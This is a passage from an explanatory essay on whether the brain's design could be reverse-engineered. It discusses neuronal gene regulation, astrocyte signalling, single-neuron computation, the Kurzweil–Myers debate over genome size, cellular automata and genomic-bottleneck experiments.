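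| Later genes and new proteins stabilise changes in synaptic strength | Hours or longer |

The times for the early genes come from *Neural substrates involved in the cognitive information processing in teleost fish*.

A neuron has thousands of synapses, and most of them had nothing to do with the new cage. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris found a likely explanation for how the new proteins change only the relevant ones. Weak stimulation normally strengthens a synapse only briefly, but in slices of rat brain the change lasted if other synapses on the same neurons had recently received strong stimulation. The weak stimulation apparently leaves a temporary chemical tag on the synapse, which lets it capture proteins that the neuron made in response to activity at other synapses.

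The timing of action potentials also affects gene activity. *Gene networks activated by specific patterns of action potentials* describes experiments on sensory neurons in which activity of the FOS gene depended on the interval between bursts, not on the size of the calcium signal. Even single pulses could turn the gene on if they came ten seconds apart.

These time scales limit what gene expression can contribute to thinking. A person recognises a face in less than half a second, before any early gene has produced a protein, so the recognition can't depend on newly made proteins. The nucleus instead helps set the synaptic strengths that the brain will use next time. This resembles the distinction between training an artificial network and running it. An engineer could therefore try to write the whole sequence as a learning rule, but an accurate rule might have to include the tags and the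 ten-second intervals as well as the activity of two connected neurons.

### How a gene can store one bit

Regulation can also hold information by itself. The simplest case is a gene whose protein turns on the same gene. If $x$ is the amount of protein, in convenient units, a model of such a gene is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{2.5x^2}{1+x^2} - x$$

The fraction is the rate at which the cell makes the protein. It rises with $x$, because the protein activates its own gene, and levels off at 2.5, because the gene has a maximum rate. The $x$ is squared because the gene responds when two copies of the protein act together. The $-x$ is the rate at which the cell loses the protein, which is proportional to how much protein the cell has.

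The amount stays constant when production equals loss, which happens at $x = 0$ and at the two solutions of $x^2 - 2.5x + 1 = 0$, 0.5 and 2. Starting the cell on either side of these levels shows which ones last. At 0.4, it makes protein at a rate of about 0.34 and loses it at 0.4, so the amount falls to 0. At 0.6, it makes 0.66 and loses 0.6, so the amount rises to 2. At 3, it makes 2.25 and loses 3, so the amount falls back to 2. The cell therefore has stable states at 0 and 2, with a threshold at 0.5.

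A brief signal that pushes the amount of protein above 0.5 leaves the gene on after the signal ends. The gene stores one bit this way, because it stays on until something pushes the amount below 0.5 again, even as the cell replaces every molecule of the protein.

Whether the gene can store a bit depends on the numbers in the equation as well as the loop. If some other protein reduces the maximum production rate from 2.5 to anything below 2, the upper state disappears and the cell can no longer store a bit. If one copy of the protein is enough to activate the gene, so that the squares become plain $x$, the only stable state is 1.5 and the gene can't store a bit either. A diagram would show a gene with an arrow pointing back to itself in every case. This is a good argument for the complexity objection, since somebody who knew every arrow in a regulatory network still might not know what it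 does.

Neurons contain loops of this kind. *Neuronal excitation upregulates Tbr1, a high-confidence risk gene of autism* describes one in which calcium entering through NMDA receptors activates the kinase CaMKII, and the neuron then makes more of the transcription factor TBR1. TBR1 in turn raises the activity of a gene for part of the NMDA receptor. But a self-reinforcing loop need not have two stable states, as the equation shows. In 1985 John Lisman proposed that a kinase able to reactivate itself could store a memory at a synapse, and CaMKII became the main candidate. When Seok-Jin Lee and colleagues measured CaMKII in single stimulated synapses in 2009, most of its activity faded within about a minute.

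### Possible states and useful states

If each gene can be on or off, every additional gene doubles the number of combinations:

$$\text{number of possible states} = 2^N$$

If each gene is either on or off, 20 genes have about a million possible combined states, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes have about $10^{6020}$, which makes describing even one cell seem hopeless.

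But the formula counts combinations as though every gene stayed on or off independently of the others. Most genes don't hold their state on their own, and their activity depends on other genes. Suppose two genes each shut the other off. If both are on, each soon suppresses the other, and if both are off, nothing keeps either of them off. Of the four possible combinations, only the two with one gene on and the other off can last, so the pair stores one bit. In a large network, such interactions can lead an enormous number of starting states to a few stable patterns.

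The human brain atlas found more than 3,000 subgroups of cells, and twelve independent on/off switches would be enough to give each its own label. Twelve bits far underestimates everything a neuron's genes record, because cells of one type also differ in their recent activity. Still, the atlas shows that the number of recognisable states can be much smaller than the number of possible combinations of active genes.

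Many of the remaining differences may not affect what the neuron computes. Two neurons could contain different amounts of an enzyme that repairs membranes and still respond identically to every input. The state of a gene in the nucleus is also poorly suited to storing detailed memories, because it applies to the whole cell, whereas each of the cell's thousands of synapses can have its own strength. Gene states seem better suited to general settings, such as how easily the neuron fires.

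### Circuits that recur

The systems biologist Uri Alon has replied more directly to the complexity objection. In 2002 he and his colleagues looked for small patterns of connection that occur much more often in real networks than in randomised ones, which they called network motifs. In the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*, they found 40 copies of a pattern called the feedforward loop, compared with about 7 expected by chance. They found the same pattern in the wiring of a worm's nervous system.

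In a feedforward loop, one gene controls another both directly and through a third. If the target gene needs both routes to be active, it responds only to a lasting signal, because a brief one ends before the slower, indirect route has switched on. When the signal stops, the direct route shuts off and the target gene turns off at once. Alon's group measured this behaviour in 2003 in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest a sugar. If the indirect route suppresses the target instead, the target can turn on quickly and then off again, producing a pulse. A gene that represses itself, an even simpler motif, reaches its working level faster than an unregulated gene.

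Alon argues that evolution keeps reusing such circuits because they work reliably, and that biological networks are often modular, with groups of parts that do a recognisable job and have few connections to the rest. In 2005 he and Nadav Kashtan used simulated evolution to offer a reason for this modularity. Circuits evolved towards a fixed goal became tangled, while those evolved towards a goal that kept changing but always combined the same smaller tasks developed separate modules for those tasks. If brain cells evolved under similar conditions, their regulation may be much easier to understand than a list of 20,000 genes would suggest.

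The best examples come from bacteria, however, and human cells combine far more signals to control each gene. A motif's shape also doesn't determine its function. In 2006 Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark showed that one common four-gene motif can behave in many ways depending on the strengths of its interactions, as the self-activating gene does. Researchers can use motifs to choose which behaviours to test for, but they still have to measure the circuit.

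### Signals that a wiring map leaves out

Much of the important regulation of a neuron begins outside it. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and norepinephrine mostly act on receptors that start a chain of reactions inside the cell rather than opening an ion channel directly. Kinases at the end of this chain may alter the neuron's ion channels, so that an input that used to cause one pulse now causes a burst of pulses or none at all.

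Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, often work over longer distances. Neurons can release them away from synapses, and they drift through the surrounding fluid for seconds or minutes. Only cells with a matching receptor respond, so whether one neuron can influence another this way depends on which genes the second neuron expresses. A map of synapses does not show gene expression. Experiments on crabs and worms confirm that such signals can change what a circuit does while its wiring stays the same.

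Three papers published together in Science in 2025 showed that neuromodulators work partly through astrocytes, star-shaped cells that biologists long regarded as support for neurons. Until recently, researchers had mostly assumed that neuromodulators worked by acting on neurons. A single human astrocyte can reach as many as 2 million synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026). Waves of calcium spread through astrocytes over seconds to minutes, but the cells do not fire electrical pulses.

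*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) explains how young zebrafish give up when swimming has no effect. The researchers held each fish still with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it, so that it seemed to the fish that it was drifting. At first, each flick of the tail moved the stripes as real swimming would. Then the researchers stopped the stripes from responding to the tail. The fish struggled harder, then stopped and stayed passive for tens of seconds.

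Neurons that release norepinephrine caused both reactions. They quickly increased swimming effort and more slowly raised calcium in astroglia, the fish's equivalent of astrocytes. The astroglia released ATP, which cells also use as fuel. Enzymes outside the cells converted the ATP to adenosine, which activated neurons that suppress swimming. The fish gave up sooner when the researchers released extra ATP, and were less inclined to stop when caffeine blocked their adenosine receptors. To check that the ATP did not come from neurons, the researchers silenced the neurons and activated the astroglia directly, and ATP still rose.

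A similar chain weakens synapses in mice. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the second paper, describes an experiment in which researchers applied norepinephrine to slices of hippocampus and measured how strongly one group of neurons excited another. The connection weakened, as expected. It weakened just as much when the researchers deleted the relevant norepinephrine receptor from neurons, but not at all when they deleted it from astrocytes. Again, the astrocytes' signal reached the neurons as adenosine. This is strong evidence about one kind of synapse, but experiments on slices can't show how much the effect matters in an awake mouse.

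*GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that astrocytes can also change what they respond to. In nerve tissue from fruit fly larvae, astrocytes reacted to dopamine, glutamate and two other transmitters only after the researchers added the fly's version of norepinephrine. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* reports that the astrocytes had moved more dopamine receptors to their surface, and that the change helped larvae turn themselves upright.

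Marc Freeman, who led the fly study, told Quanta Magazine that knowing the connections between neurons is not enough to understand how the brain works. These experiments support his claim, because in each one the response to a signal changed over seconds or minutes while the wiring stayed the same. A model containing only neurons and synapses could not have explained that change.

Yet the function of the zebrafish pathway is easy to describe, even though researchers had to untangle a hormone-like signal, two cell types, several enzymes and at least two receptors to work it out. Calcium in the astroglia builds up with each failed attempt, and past a certain point the fish stops. A programmer could write this in a few lines of code, as a counter that rises with each failure, slowly runs down, and stops the swimming when it reaches a limit. The pathway is also one of Alon's motifs, and Chen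 and colleagues describe it as a feedforward motif. Norepinephrine promotes swimming by a fast route and suppresses it by a slow one, which produces a pulse of effort.

Other cases may be harder to simplify. Giving up has an obvious start and finish, and it was studied in an animal whose whole brain researchers can watch. Nobody has an equally short description of what purpose weakening serves in the mouse synapses. There may also be no general rule, because when their calcium rose, the fly astrocytes excited neurons, whereas astrocytes in earlier studies inhibited them. Kevin Guttenplan told The Transmitter that calcium is less clearly related to what an astrocyte does than to what a neuron does.

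### How much can one neuron compute?

The standard artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive on the same branch of a dendrite can affect one another before they reach the cell body. To measure how much difference this makes, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron.

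Beniaguev and colleagues began with a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They sent random patterns of input to its synapses and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. A successful network needed five to eight layers. In an earlier version of the study, they used seven layers of 128 units each, and found that a network predicting a very simple model neuron with no dendrites needed just one hidden unit.

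Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed them from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. An NMDA receptor responds to the voltage around it, so its effect depends on whether neighbouring synapses are active. It also stays open long enough to combine inputs that arrive tens of milliseconds apart. The receptor that starts the signal to the nucleus therefore also makes the neuron's immediate response more complicated.

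The result is often summarised as one brain cell being equivalent to hundreds of artificial ones. Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound, since a smaller network that they had not tried might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model with slowly fading internal memories, more like those of a real cell. It reached the same standard of accuracy with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, against about 10 million in the original network. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a brain cell's branches do, needed only about 8,000.

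So a large part of the apparent complexity came from the tool the first team used to measure it. Some of it was real, because the smaller model still needed about 20 internal memories and performed much worse if it could only add its inputs together. Both teams were also imitating a simulation that left out gene expression and astrocytes.

A neuron can be hard to imitate without its complexity being useful. Describing a transistor accurately takes many equations, but a digital circuit uses it only as a switch. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tests usefulness more directly. The researchers adjusted the strengths and positions of the synapses on a simulated rat neuron until it could classify images and sounds. It also learned to tell whether the number of active inputs among ten was odd or even, which no single standard artificial neuron can do.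 The neuron evidently has the capacity for these tasks, but the researchers found the right settings with an algorithm that had access to a complete mathematical copy of the neuron, and a brain may have no way to find them.

Recordings from living animals suggest that neurons usually behave more simply. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested how well the activity of a neuron could be predicted from the activity of others if each had a separate effect:

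$$P(\text{fires}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't, $w_i$ is its weight, $b$ is the neuron's general tendency to fire, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This is the standard artificial neuron. It can't represent a cell that fires when exactly one of two inputs is active, because the effect of each input in such a cell depends on the other.

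In a recording of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, the formula accounted for over 90 percent of the typical neuron's variability, using 214 other neurons as inputs. It did equally well in the mouse visual cortex. In a worm, it accounted for 62 percent using only five inputs.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory models, because a neuron could be capable of elaborate calculations but seldom perform them. Lynn also predicted each neuron's activity from the most informative other neurons, which may not have been connected to it. Two neurons that both respond to the same corner of a maze will predict each other well even if neither affects the other. In addition, the hippocampal recording was divided into steps of 0.03 seconds, which are long enough to hide the millisecond timing that the simulations reproduced. The formula is good evidence that a simple description can capture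 what a population of neurons does, but weaker evidence about how each cell does it.

Some evidence from living animals suggests that dendrites work separately from the cell body. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports an experiment in which mice explored a virtual environment with water at certain places. When the water moved, the dendrites of some hippocampal neurons kept signalling the old places for longer than the cell bodies did. When the whole environment changed, the outlying dendrites adapted before the cell bodies did. This could help an animal learn quickly without overwriting what it knows. However, the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau pointed out that the dendrites may have been reflecting activity elsewhere in the network, because neurons in that region are so heavily interconnected.

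Human neurons may be more complex than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that artificial networks of any given depth imitate a model of a human neuron less accurately than a model of the corresponding rat neuron. The human model could also produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven events in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in the rat model. If this extra capacity contributes to human intelligence, an engineer could still supply it by adding artificial units, though this would make the network larger.

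### Can AI read the regulatory network?

Even if regulation is modular, researchers still have to find the modules, and much of the basic map for human cells is missing. Enhancers are DNA segments that activate genes. The genome contains hundreds of thousands of them, perhaps millions, and one enhancer may influence several genes, some of them millions of DNA letters away. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Quanta Magazine it was "embarrassing" that biologists still don't know where all the enhancers are or which genes they control.

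Finding a gene's enhancers would not be enough to predict which proteins a cell makes. A protein motor brings an enhancer to a distant gene by pulling the DNA into a loop, and these loops keep changing, so even two cells of the same type never have their DNA arranged in quite the same way. After copying a gene into RNA, the cell can cut and rejoin the copy in different ways to make different proteins, or destroy the copy before any protein is made from it.

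Biologists increasingly use AI to predict the outcome without working out each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts, among other things, how active the genes will be in many cell types and how a mutation would change that. Evo 2 and Genos also learn from very large collections of genomes. These models could help an engineer a good deal, for instance by narrowing down which of a thousand DNA differences affects a receptor. Bickmore expects AlphaGenome to be useful but thinks the biggest gap is in the data, which do not cover all the body's cell types or how they change during development.

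A neuron and its neighbors have essentially the same DNA, both before and after a mouse explores a new cage. A model given only the DNA sequence can predict what a typical cell of a given type will do, but not which early genes were active in a particular neuron an hour ago or which of its synapses carry a tag. Researchers have to measure the neuron to find out, and most methods for measuring the activity of all its genes destroy it. Those methods capture each neuron at only one moment, so researchers have to infer the order of events from many different cells.

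## Does the small size of the genome show that the brain's design is simple?

The human genome would fit on a memory stick, and Ray Kurzweil has argued from this that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself appears. PZ Myers thinks the argument misunderstands how brains develop. Kurzweil is mostly right that a small genome limits how much inherited design there is to discover, but the limit is a poor guide to how hard that design will be to discover. Biologists still don't understand most of the regulation inside a neuron, for example.

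### A million lines of code

Kurzweil presented his calculation at a conference in 2010, according to Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

$$3\times10^{9}\ \text{base pairs}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 750\ \text{million bytes}$$

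Kurzweil estimated that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, that removing repetition would shrink it to 50 million, and that half of those describe the brain. At 25 bytes per line, the brain's 25 million bytes would make a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, who runs a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that about a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

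The compression step is doubtful. Kurzweil described it as lossless, meaning the exact sequence could be recovered, but lossless programs designed for DNA shrink the human genome by only about a fifth. His figure makes more sense as an estimate of the DNA that matters. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8 percent of the human genome, which would be about 60 million bytes. Assigning half of the total to the brain is also arbitrary, since most genes are active in the brain and most of those also function elsewhere in the body.

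Even the uncompressed genome is tiny compared with the brain's wiring, however. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated what it would take to list every connection. In a brain of $10^{11}$ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, and there are about $10^{14}$ connections:

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

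That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room for a full wiring list. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a table of all possible connections among the worm's 302 neurons needs only about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome can't contain such a list, so it must provide rules that many neurons follow.

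### Myers's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Myers replied that Kurzweil had mistaken the data for the program. In his view, the genome supplies molecular tools and conditions for using them, and the program is development itself, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, whose function researchers had to discover by experiment. Another was FABP7, a protein of only 132 amino acids, which he estimated Kurzweil would compress to 8 bytes. Experiments on mice showed that some developing brain cells make much less FABP7 if they lack certain Notch receptors, which receive signals from neighbouring cells, a dependence that the protein's own sequence does not reveal.

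Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome. He said he had mentioned the genome only to argue against the belief that the brain's design is complex enough to need trillions of lines of code. He also pointed to repetition in the brain, writing that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. He said he had predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one.

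In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers also rejected the limit. He argued that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result if the seed starts a process whose interactions keep adding information. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel processor wouldn't show that Microsoft Word is simple. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron is also unique in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify.

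### Can development add information?

Whether Myers is right about the seed depends on where the added information comes from. Mathematicians can measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, a process whose outcome is fixed by its starting point adds almost no complexity, however elaborate the result, because the instruction to run it from that point is short. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* uses this measure to make the same argument as Kurzweil. Citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, it concludes that the brain is many orders of magnitude less complex than the data needed to map it would suggest.

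But DNA isn't the only thing that shapes a brain. If $K$ is the length of the shortest description, then apart from a small overhead

$$K(\text{brain}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{cell}) + K(\text{environment}) + K(\text{chance})$$

Kurzweil counted only the genome, and tried to exclude the environment by limiting his claim to the brain before it interacts with its surroundings. The neurologist Steven Novella objected, in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, depth perception needs two working eyes, and language areas need exposure to language. Kurzweil's limit therefore excludes the environment less completely than he thought, but an engineer can supply much of the missing input with a camera and some recorded speech, without discovering anything. Kurzweil himself said that even a perfect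 simulation would need training. The distinction between the brain's design and what it later learns also weakens Myers's example of the processor, since programmers write Word separately, much as people acquire knowledge after the brain has formed.

Chance adds a great deal of detail to the brain as it develops, but perhaps little that general intelligence requires. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) note in *The Genomic Code* that genetically identical animals develop differently even in almost identical conditions. Each of these animals has a working brain, so an engineer who wanted general intelligence wouldn't need to copy the chance details of any one brain, though someone trying to emulate a particular person would.

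A bigger problem is that a genome does nothing without an egg and the chemistry that makes proteins fold and stick together. An engineer with only a computer would have to reproduce these in software. The basic laws of physics are short, but a program that used them to simulate an embryo atom by atom would be hopelessly slow. A faster program would need measured facts about what proteins do, such as the effects of RHEB, and these would make it longer.

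A million lines is therefore an estimate of how long the design is when a living cell runs it. An equivalent computer program might be much longer, or it might be shorter because it could leave out everything that exists only to build a brain from cells.

### Length, unfolding and search

Kurzweil's arithmetic measures only the length of a description, not how much computation it takes to unfold the description into a finished object or how hard the description is to find. A simple system called a cellular automaton shows how much these can differ.

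Imagine a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. This is Rule 110:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

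The new values, 01101110, are the number 110 in binary, and they fit in one byte. From a single 1, the rule produces 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111, and soon an irregular tangle of structures. The pattern grows by one cell per step, so the first million steps take about 500 billion updates. Yet the rule, the starting cell and the number of steps are enough to describe the millionth row completely.

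Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. That row has to contain the program, so the single byte that defines the rule doesn't specify the whole computation. But the proof means there can be no general method for predicting everything the rule will do. Physicists call a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all million of them.

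Rule 110 is easy to find by comparison, because only 256 rules of this kind exist and anyone who watched a few rows could work out which one was operating. A program of 25 million bytes has $2^{200{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. Neuroscientists have working brains to study, so they wouldn't search these versions blindly, but good data don't guarantee success.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, showed this with a cellular automaton on a grid. In the Game of Life, a cell with exactly three live neighbours is live at the next step, a cell with two keeps its state, and any other cell is dead. They worked out by hand a neural network with just 25 weights that predicts one step perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of the same design on a million examples, starting from random weights, and only three found a solution. None of the smallest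 possible networks learned to predict two or more steps, although perfect solutions existed for those too. With three times as many internal units, more than half the networks learned to predict a single step.

So a solution can be very short and still be hard to find, and the search may work better with a larger network than the problem requires. The difficulty also depends on the tools used in the search. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that the task becomes much easier with a better choice of the function each unit applies to its inputs.

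Much of the 2010 dispute comes from confusing these quantities. Kurzweil's argument was about the length of the description, but his two-decade forecast was about search. Myers's examples show that unfolding and search are hard, but the description could still be short.

### Does a brain have to be grown?

The neurobiologist Hiesinger thinks human-like intelligence requires a growth process because of how the genome directs development. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain*, he describes development as a loop in which a cell activates parts of its genome, and the products determine which parts it can activate next. Some steps are possible only once. He told Brain Inspired that a cell may need an unlikely combination of some 30 proteins to use a particular piece of DNA. On his account, growing a brain takes very little information and describing the finished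 brain takes a great deal, but nobody can get from one to the other without running the process. The brain "knows no shortcuts", according to Princeton University Press' summary of his book, *The Self-Assembling Brain*.

Hiesinger also criticises some AI researchers for the opposite mistake to Kurzweil's. They reason that the genome's gigabyte is too little to matter, so intelligence must come almost entirely from learning. Hiesinger replies that growth can turn a gigabyte into far more information. That is true if information means the length of a list of every connection, but not if it means the shortest description. Either way, the researchers' conclusion doesn't follow. His favourite counterexample is the monarch butterfly, which weighs about half a gram and migrates thousands of kilometres without being taught to by another butterfly.

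Hiesinger has good reason to think that nobody could predict a brain by inspecting its genome. It is less clear that engineers must therefore grow one. The millionth row of Rule 110 is hard to calculate from the rule, but anyone who already has the row can copy it. Similarly, researchers can study adult brains directly, which is difficult for other reasons but doesn't require replaying their development.

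An engineer may also need only an approximate result. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find simplified versions of all 256 one-byte rules by grouping cells into blocks, and succeeded for 240. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if you group its cells in threes and count a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule that makes solid regions steadily shrink. The large-scale behaviour is therefore easy to predict, even though the fine detail remains unpredictable.

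How much this helps depends on what the simplified version leaves out. The only fully predictable version of Rule 110 that *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* found is trivial, since it shows little more than that one pattern of five cells never appears after the start. The paper adds that other simplifications reduce the work by a constant factor without making Rule 110 predictable in general. Nobody knows whether brain development is more like Rule 146 or Rule 110 in this respect. *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (2025) says there is still no theory that predicts how much information a self-organising process will generate from its rules.

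Hiesinger's conclusion also depends on what he wants to build. He told TechTalks that "human-level" intelligence makes little sense as a goal, because human intelligence is a particular kind of intelligence, not a level on a scale. An AGI of that kind might well need to grow as a human brain does, but a system that only has to learn and do what people can do might get its structure another way. He also acknowledges that nobody has shown that a grown network can do something a trained one can't. When he and his colleagues compared the two approaches on a single task, evolving a genome to grow the network took far more time and energy than training a network directly.

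### Squeezing a network through a genome

Zador agrees with Hiesinger that brains start life with a lot of useful structure. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, citing two species of deer mouse that dig very different burrows. Young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. But Zador emphasises how little the genome can hold, rather than the long process of growth that Hiesinger stresses. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because it would force evolution to keep general wiring rules and discard details that apply to only one situation. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one, so human ancestors could presumably have evolved a larger genome if that had been an advantage.

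Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea by making a small neural network serve as the genome of a larger one. They gave each neuron in the large network a binary label, roughly like the molecular markers on a real neuron's surface. The small network received the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, then adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting connections. They used the small network to rebuild the large one and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well a rebuilt network performed before further training.

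| Task | Compression | Performance when rebuilt | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Recognising objects in colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. The researchers also tested networks on making a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible, though they reported the main results for only 4.9-fold compression. Uncompressed networks often made the cheetah tumble or slide on its back, while compressed ones learned to make it run normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

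These experiments show that a short description can produce a capable network without a long process of growth. The small network can calculate each connection independently, so it can generate the full network quickly. This is evidence against any general claim that compressed intelligence has to unfold step by step, although Shuvaev and colleagues say their method isn't a realistic model of development. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) likewise found that compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones on two other tasks, and suggests that a network's size may be a poor guide to how hard its task is.

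The experiments give much less support to the idea that the short description is easy to find. The small network learned from connections that ordinary training had already found, so compression didn't remove the need for that training. Rebuilt networks started with higher scores but learned no faster from there. Those built for handwritten digits were slightly slower than untrained networks at learning to recognise clothes. On photographs, however, rules for the first two layers transferred well to a new task, which fits Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck preserves general features. Even so, 3,500-fold compression is far short of the 100,000-fold or more needed to fit the cortex's wiring into the human genome, and playing BeamRider is far from general intelligence.

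### Short but hard to read

Kurzweil's comparison with lines of code suggests that a patient programmer could read the genome. Mitchell and Cheney think the genome is compressed in a way that would make this very difficult. They compare it to the middle of an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes data, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The network has to use a small set of numbers, called latent variables, to capture what horses have in common. It can then generate pictures of new horses. But a single number needn't correspond to the legs or the mane, because the numbers produce the picture jointly.

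In their analogy, evolution compresses the organism into the genome and development decompresses it. DNA directly encodes only how strongly molecules attach to one another. Together, these attachments make some developmental events more likely than others. No stretch of DNA describes a finished part of the body. This would explain why a typical trait depends on many genes and a typical gene affects many traits.

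Mitchell and Cheney list several of the analogy's gaps as open questions. Engineers train an autoencoder's decoder in advance, whereas an embryo has to build its own decoders as it grows, changing which parts of its DNA are accessible. Engineers can also calculate how much each weight in an artificial network contributed to an error, and it is unclear how evolution achieves anything similar. They also don't yet know what the latent variables physically consist of. If Mitchell and Cheney are broadly right, an engineer can't expect to find a specific stretch of the genome that describes the cortex's learning algorithm, even if the algorithm is simple.

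### What happened to Myers's predictions

In 2010 Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein's sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. He also guaranteed, again correctly, that biologists wouldn't have measured all the functions and interactions of every protein involved in the brain by then.

In late 2020, however, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the protein-folding problem, which he had used to show how far off Kurzweil's goal was. Later systems also predict how proteins bind to one another and to DNA, but they don't predict what that binding does in a particular neuron.

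AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's final shape from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had already determined, along with the sequences of related proteins, without simulating the folding step by step. Its success should make people cautious about claims that predicting the outcome of a complicated physical process always requires simulating it. But this shortcut depended on decades of experiments and a clear way to score each answer. Nobody has a comparable collection of genomes matched with fully described brains, or an agreed way to score an explanation of how a brain works.

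### What the genome implies for the shortcut

The shortcut works only if people can find and describe the crucial mechanism with current or near-future methods. The genome is too small for the brain's inherited design to consist of trillions of unrelated details, which removes one reason to think they can't. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) infers that regularity must dominate the brain's structure, which is probably right about whatever the genome specifies. Even uncompressed, the genome's 750 million bytes equal only 30 million lines of code at Kurzweil's rate, and programmers already maintain software of that size.

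But those programmers can read comments and ask colleagues what a function is for. The genome's size is no evidence that its rules are easy to understand or that they divide neatly into parts. It also can't show how much of the design concerns intelligence. If Byrnes is right to separate a learning subsystem from the instincts that steer it, the core algorithm might take up a very small share of the genome, but researchers would have to study brains to establish that.

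The limit on length also doesn't support any particular date. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much neuroscientists already knew or how much remained, so he couldn't extrapolate from the speed of progress. Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the project to sequence the human genome, which started slowly and finished early. Novella pointed out that the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to sequence as the first, whereas each advance in understanding the brain may expose a harder problem. The small genome is better evidence about where to look, because if rules generate most of the wiring, neuroscientists may learn more by looking for those rules than by recording every connection, as *Comments and General Discussion* recommends.

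## What have wiring maps and brain simulations explained so far?

If researchers can't read the brain's design from the genome, they can try to work it out by studying brains directly. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Biologists have had one for a whole animal, a tiny worm, since 1986. Connectomes have helped researchers predict which neurons respond to a taste or a moving edge, and some of what the animal does next. But nobody has used one to build a working copy of any animal, including the worm.

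### Thirty neurons in a crab

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles of a crab's stomach. Neuroscientists worked out its wiring decades ago. Its best-studied output is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn, roughly once a second, to filter food.

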